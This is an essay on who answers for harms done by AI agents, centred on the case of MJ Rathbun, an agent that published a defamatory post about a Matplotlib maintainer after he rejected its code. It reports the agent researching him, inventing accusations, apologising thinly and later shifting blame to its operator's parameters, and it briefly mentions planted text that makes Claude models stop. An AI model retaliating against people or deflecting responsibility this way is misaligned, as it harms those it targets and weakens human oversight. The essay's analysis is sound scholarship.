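People may want to punish someone for a harm even when nobody deserves to be punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, calls this mismatch the retribution gap and thinks it is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. If a robot runs over a pedestrian, an insurance company can pay for his broken leg, but it can't take the blame on the robot's behalf.

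According to the Gradient's essay, Danaher worries that people will look for scapegoats, such as programmers who took every reasonable precaution. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) and found that they wanted to punish automated agents for causing harm, even though they didn't attribute mental states to the agents. Danaher had predicted that people wouldn't want to punish robots, because robots wouldn't seem to deserve it. But respondents didn't believe that punishing the agents would achieve either retribution or deterrence, and they were unwilling to give the agents the assets and physical independence that legal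 punishment would require. They may have wanted to express disapproval, or wanted something to happen after a serious harm, without thinking that a machine could deserve to suffer.

One reason to punish a machine might be to express disapproval, which people can understand even if the machine can't. Huq reports that Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered a case for punishing AI and rejected it, partly because they thought it would require large changes to the criminal law and might gradually lead to rights for AI. A public inquiry could condemn what happened without implying that the machine could understand.

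*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the desire for retribution. It treats the intuitions behind the retribution gap as deontological, or based on duty, and offers a debunking argument against such intuitions. A debunking argument tries to show that how people came to hold a belief gives them no reason to think it is true. If the argument succeeds, a strong desire to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment.

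That would not deal with everything a victim wants. The wife of the man in intensive care may want revenge, but also to know why the agent moved him and what will stop it happening to someone else. If the clinic deleted the agent in front of her, she might feel better for a while. But if she then learned that the same weights were still running the waiting list under another name, she would be right to feel deceived by the clinic.

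## The tests applied to one case, and who answers when the agent cannot

The clinic's waiting list is an invented case, so we can stipulate what the agent knew and who had instructed it. In a real case, somebody has to work this out from whatever the agent and its operator left behind. In February 2026, an artificial agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh described what happened in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

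### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review the changes that other programmers propose. Coding agents had sent so many poor proposals that the project had begun to require a human who could show that they understood the code. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, new software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on the internet by itself. Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said it would make one operation take 36% less time.

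Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. He had found the improvement himself and set it aside for beginners, and he explained in his second post that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

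Rathbun then looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. Rathbun claimed he felt threatened and was protecting his ego, and presented made-up details as fact. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a log of the episode on its own website, Rathbun complained that Shambaugh's 25% speedup had been accepted while its own 36% speedup was refused. The log's list of lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

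Rathbun also apologised in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, another post dated 11 February, saying that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to write about the work, not the people. The attack stayed online. The next day, in *Navigating Open Source as an AI Assistant* (2026), Rathbun wrote that some people in open source were hostile to it and that it had "learned to sit with that".

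The operator came forward anonymously some days later. According to Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before Rathbun published it. The operator's messages to the agent were typically five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". When it passed on complaints about the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally and let it keep running, which it did for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

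Other programmers disagreed about whom to blame. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than his. In *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a contributor to Sysdig's community forum called the operator's behavior abhorrent and said AI needed supervision. Simon Willison, a developer with a widely read blog, thought the agent was ["autonomous enough"](#) to have answered the refusal with a post of its own.

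A reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), pointed out that nobody could know whether the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, relied on outward signs, such as code that was clearly machine-written and a profile full of the crustacean emoji that OpenClaw's users favour.

### Did Rathbun act for moral reasons?

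Rathbun's posts are full of moral language. The agent argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits and not by who wrote it, which is a recognisable principle of fairness. It gave a reason for attacking Shambaugh, that he had discriminated against it. But nobody has published the agent's reasoning or a full log of its input when it wrote the attack, so we can't tell whether that was its real reason.

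A defender of machine responsibility could say that Rathbun weighed fairness and misjudged it, as people often do. She could add that it treated a man's reputation as something to use against him, which looks like the indifference that Arpaly thinks blameworthy. A sceptic would reply that the internet contains many complaints from programmers about rejected code, and that a language model could produce another one without caring about fairness.

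An experiment could help decide whether Rathbun objected to discrimination or would have attacked anyone who rejected its code, whatever the reason. If it objected to discrimination, it should have reacted more calmly to a refusal that treated everyone alike, such as a freeze on all changes until the next release. But the operator says they switched between several models from different companies, and nobody can repeat the episode exactly without knowing which one was running that night.

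The apology doesn't settle the matter either. Rathbun condemned Shambaugh and then itself on the same date. A person might do the same after calming down, but Rathbun might also have been following the operator's instruction to be more professional. Rathbun could put moral considerations into words, but nobody has shown that they affected what it did, because nobody has run the experiment.

### Was the attack Rathbun's own?

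OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and not stand down when it was right. The file's "only real rule" was not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. It included no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was compared with the elaborate tricks people normally use to make a model misbehave.

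Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence for the first possibility is Rathbun's activity on GitHub. According to his third post on The Shamblog, Rathbun worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack about eight hours in. This shows that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show what the operator had told it to do. The operator could have sent it a message at any time.

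These odds are one man's estimate, but they show how much a defender has to prove. Suppose a judge will hold the agent responsible only if the attack more likely than not expressed the agent's own values. She would have to be more than two-thirds sure that it did so *if nobody directed it*, because 0.75 × 2/3 is only 0.5.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. Misspelt lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human. But the file invited the agent to revise it, and the operator couldn't say when "Don't stand down" was added. The operator suspected that the agent had picked up some changes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A defender would say that lines Rathbun wrote for itself make the attack more its own. A sceptic would answer, with Courtenage, that it could only choose its revisions by standards somebody had already given it. Authorship alone doesn't give either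 of them much support, because a teenager may come to hold opinions she copied from a website, or write a manifesto for a dare without believing it.

A better reason for doubt is that we have little of Rathbun's other conduct to compare with the attack, and Shambaugh noted that the agent made no other attacks. As with the clinic's agent, an investigator could put several models in the same position, with the same file, and see which retaliate. If none do, the operator's story becomes harder to believe.

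### Could anyone take it up with Rathbun?

In his reply to the agent on GitHub, Shambaugh explained why the project reserved some tasks for newcomers. He told the agent that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response and that it should have asked for an explanation instead. He offered it grace and asked for the same in return. He spoke to the agent as if it could understand a complaint, but he wrote that responsibility for an agent's conduct "rests on whoever deployed it".

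Rathbun's apology repeats much of what Shambaugh had said. He had mentioned review burden, trust and the health of the community, and Rathbun wrote that maintainers set limits because of "review burden, community goals, and trust". He had told it to ask for clarification, and it wrote that doing so was the right move. A defender would call this listening, but a sceptic would point out that summarising a message and agreeing with it is among the easiest things a language model does.

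Rathbun's later conduct is better evidence, because it had promised to read projects' policies before contributing, and anyone could check whether it did what it promised. It went on submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh has published the data on its GitHub activity. Someone could go through the later proposals to see whether it stayed away from projects that didn't want code from agents, including those whose rules were worded differently from Matplotlib's. If it did, Shambaugh's complaint had reached something that could act on it, and otherwise the complaint had produced only a polite reply.

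Rathbun's later remarks are discouraging. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes in his third post, it objected to the argument that its operator was responsible but didn't accept responsibility itself. It wrote that "I can only operate within the parameters I was given", and that a boss who corrects an employee only afterwards "bears less responsibility" than one who urges restraint beforehand. But the boss who said nothing until the damage was done has more to answer for. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and that nobody should rely on it much. Still, an agent that had really accepted the complaint in its first apology in February probably wouldn't have attributed its conduct to somebody else's parameters a few days later.

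### What a real apology would involve

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Relations in Public* (1971), described an apology as splitting a person into two parts, one that is guilty of the offence and one that stands with the victim in condemning it. This helps explain why an apology can be worth having even when it repairs nothing. If a neighbour says he was wrong to read your post, you learn that he now accepts the rule he broke, and that you won't have to argue for it again.

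For Rathbun's apology to count as answering for the attack, it would have to do at least four things:

- **Say accurately what it did.** Rathbun called its post personal and unfair, but didn't say which of its claims about Shambaugh were false.
- **Accept that it did it.** The later comment about parameters counts against this.
- **Recognise whom it wronged, and how.** Rathbun said that it hadn't upheld the project's code of conduct. Shambaugh's main complaint was that it had tried to ruin his reputation.
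- **Act accordingly.** It could have taken the attack down or put a correction at the top. It had published the post itself, so it presumably had the means.

Some philosophers would also require remorse, which again raises whether guilt has to be felt. But a judge can find this apology inadequate without settling that question, because it fails requirements that don't involve feeling.

The same affair produced a better example. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh thought this was how accountability should work. Readers knew who had made the mistake, what rule he had broken and whose reputation would suffer if it happened again. The operator's apology is worse than the agent's in one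 respect, since "if" leaves open whether Shambaugh was harmed at all, but it is better in another, because the operator certainly could have meant it.

### Could a sanction reach Rathbun?

Shambaugh wrote that a personal attack like this would normally lead to an immediate ban from the project, but he held off because the situation was so new. A commenter on his third post reported that many people had planted text in the agent's blog and code that makes Claude models refuse to continue. That could stop an agent running on Claude, but it is closer to sabotage than to punishment.

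A ban would have stopped Rathbun from doing the one thing it existed to do, so a defender could call it a real loss. She would still need evidence that the agent considered such losses before acting. Its log lists possible next steps, including an appeal to the other maintainers, but doesn't mention that they might ban the agent. A sceptic would say that only the operator, whose name nobody knew, could have lost anything.

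The agent asked what an operator could "actually do to an autonomous agent" beyond adding a note to its prompt. The operator could have withdrawn its access to GitHub or switched it off, and the agent did eventually go quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. This prevented further harm from that copy, but the operator has published its personality file, so anyone could start a very similar agent. Deleting the agent would punish it very little because, as Shambaugh described it, it is "ephemeral, editable", and easy to duplicate without end.

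### When a test fails

The four tests probably don't establish that Rathbun is accountable. The most serious gap is in the second test, because nobody knows enough about the model, its instructions or its wider conduct to call the attack Rathbun's own. Whoever is judging the case should now ask what each person involved did, knew and could have prevented.

The operator has to answer for the decisions they made, whether or not the agent could also answer for its own. Any responsibility the agent bears does not reduce the operator's, just as neither of two men who push a car off a cliff is less guilty because the other helped. Shambaugh's three possibilities show how little the operator's responsibility depends on the agent.

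| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | What the human has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack without direction | 75% | Letting it publish unread posts about real people, telling it not to ask, and leaving it running afterwards |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The attack itself |
| A human pretended to be an agent | 5% | The attack, and the pretence |

In the first case, the operator's responsibility also changes over time. They might say they hadn't foreseen the attack, and the question is then whether they should have. Once the agent had told them about the complaints, they could no longer plead ignorance. They could have read the post in five minutes and taken it down in one. In a way, they therefore behaved worse over the next six days than they had before the attack, even if the agent had become no more dangerous.

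Other people may also bear some responsibility. The default OpenClaw file encouraged agents to rewrite their own personalities, and one of Shambaugh's readers argued that the basic flaw was the lack of a safeguard beneath that file. The companies whose models Rathbun used might have trained them to refuse such a task. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse it when asked through their own websites. But the companies' share of responsibility depends on facts nobody has, including which model wrote the attack.

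### Blaming the machine so that people escape

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling. This was false, and the airline refused him the discount. He took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 it rejected this "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him for relying on its website.

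Air Canada's argument failed, but others may argue the same way. One sign is an account that describes only what the machine did and leaves out who bought it, instructed it or gave it access. The operator of MJ Rathbun comes close to this in writing "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to write the post attacking someone. That may be true, but it leaves out the decision to let the agent publish without review. The AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1373*, even lists MJ Rathbun itself as one of the agent's deployers, alongside an unknown person.

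Another sign is that the person blaming the machine would otherwise have to pay, apologise or resign. Dong and Bocian reported a self-interest bias, so someone with no stake in the outcome should check that person's claims.

The agent can also supply the excuse. Rathbun's comment about bosses and employees was in effect a defence of its operator, and a company could easily get a better defence by having its agent take full responsibility in every apology to a customer. A customer who gets such an apology should ask who will put things right, because if nobody will, the apology has only protected the company.

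### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame whichever human was nearest. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system and the reputation of those who built it.

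One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying, and it returned control to them just when their speed readings had failed. An investigator who considers only the pilots' errors overlooks the people whose decisions made those errors likely.

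The self-driving Uber's fatal crash in Arizona is harder to classify because the safety driver had some control, but the company had a great deal. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but decided not to charge the company. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't merely a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when a machine does nearly all the work.

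To decide whether someone is culpable or only a crumple zone, a judge can ask what a competent person could have done in the same position, with the same time, training and information. Suppose a company gives an employee 400 agents to supervise, shows her each of their posts for five seconds and tells her she is responsible for all of them. If one publishes an attack like Rathbun's, she was formally responsible but had hardly any means of preventing it, given the number of agents and the time per post that her managers chose.

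Rathbun's operator, by contrast, had only one agent, had chosen its powers, and received its reports. They lacked control mainly because they didn't exercise it, so they can't complain that they were made the crumple zone.

### Deciding beforehand who answers

If people wait until something goes wrong to assign responsibility, everyone has a reason to blame someone else. Parthemore and Whitby therefore wanted armed forces to divide responsibility for a robot before using it. Matplotlib's rule applies the same idea on a small scale by requiring a human who understands each change, which settles in advance who has to explain the change if it breaks something.

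The Rathbun case shows that such a rule can't make the responsible person come forward. Shambaugh knew that the operator was responsible but had no way to find out who it was. He wanted rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their owners and make operators liable, and he wanted platforms such as GitHub to have a duty to enforce them. A registry of owners would have a drawback, because many people have good reasons to publish anonymously. But an agent could carry an identifier that the platform matched to a person only after a serious complaint, much as passers-by can't learn a driver's address from a number plate.

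Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), a reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever such a weapon does, even if nothing else connects her to the result. In exchange for this "blank check" responsibility, she would get the prestige of the office. A general who accepted these terms, for example, would have to answer for a massacre by robots she had never seen.

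By signing, the general accepts a duty to answer for what the weapon does, and somebody can take on a duty by agreeing to it. It seems right that a signature can't make her guilty, and that she deserves no blame if she took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still killed civilians. She would still have to explain what happened, face the families and perhaps resign, just as a father who agrees to pay for his son's broken windows has to pay even though he didn't break them.

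The proposal would also affect what people do beforehand. Someone who must answer for everything an agent publishes under her own name will probably want to read some of it. If no one is willing to sign, that is evidence that those who know the agent best don't trust it. The signer must have high standing, because otherwise a company could pay a junior employee to sign and take the blame. The signer should also have the power to stop the agent, since without it she could apologize for harm but not prevent it.

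### What California's law rules out

California has barred one of these evasions by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An airline sued in California could therefore no longer defend itself by claiming that its chatbot had acted by itself.

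Under the law, the person suing still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable or that somebody else was at fault. These defences matter for both errors. An employee who had no real control can use them to point to the managers who did, but they also give a developer and an operator plenty of opportunity to blame each other.

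If a California court heard a claim against Rathbun's operator, the operator couldn't win by saying that the agent had decided to write the attack. They could argue that nobody would have expected it from such a mild personality file, and the court would have to consider whether a reasonable person would have let an agent with instructions not to stand down publish anything it wrote. A moral judge should ask much the same question about the operator, and neither the judge nor the court needs a theory of machine minds to answer it. But the court would need a defendant, and the operator has never given their name.
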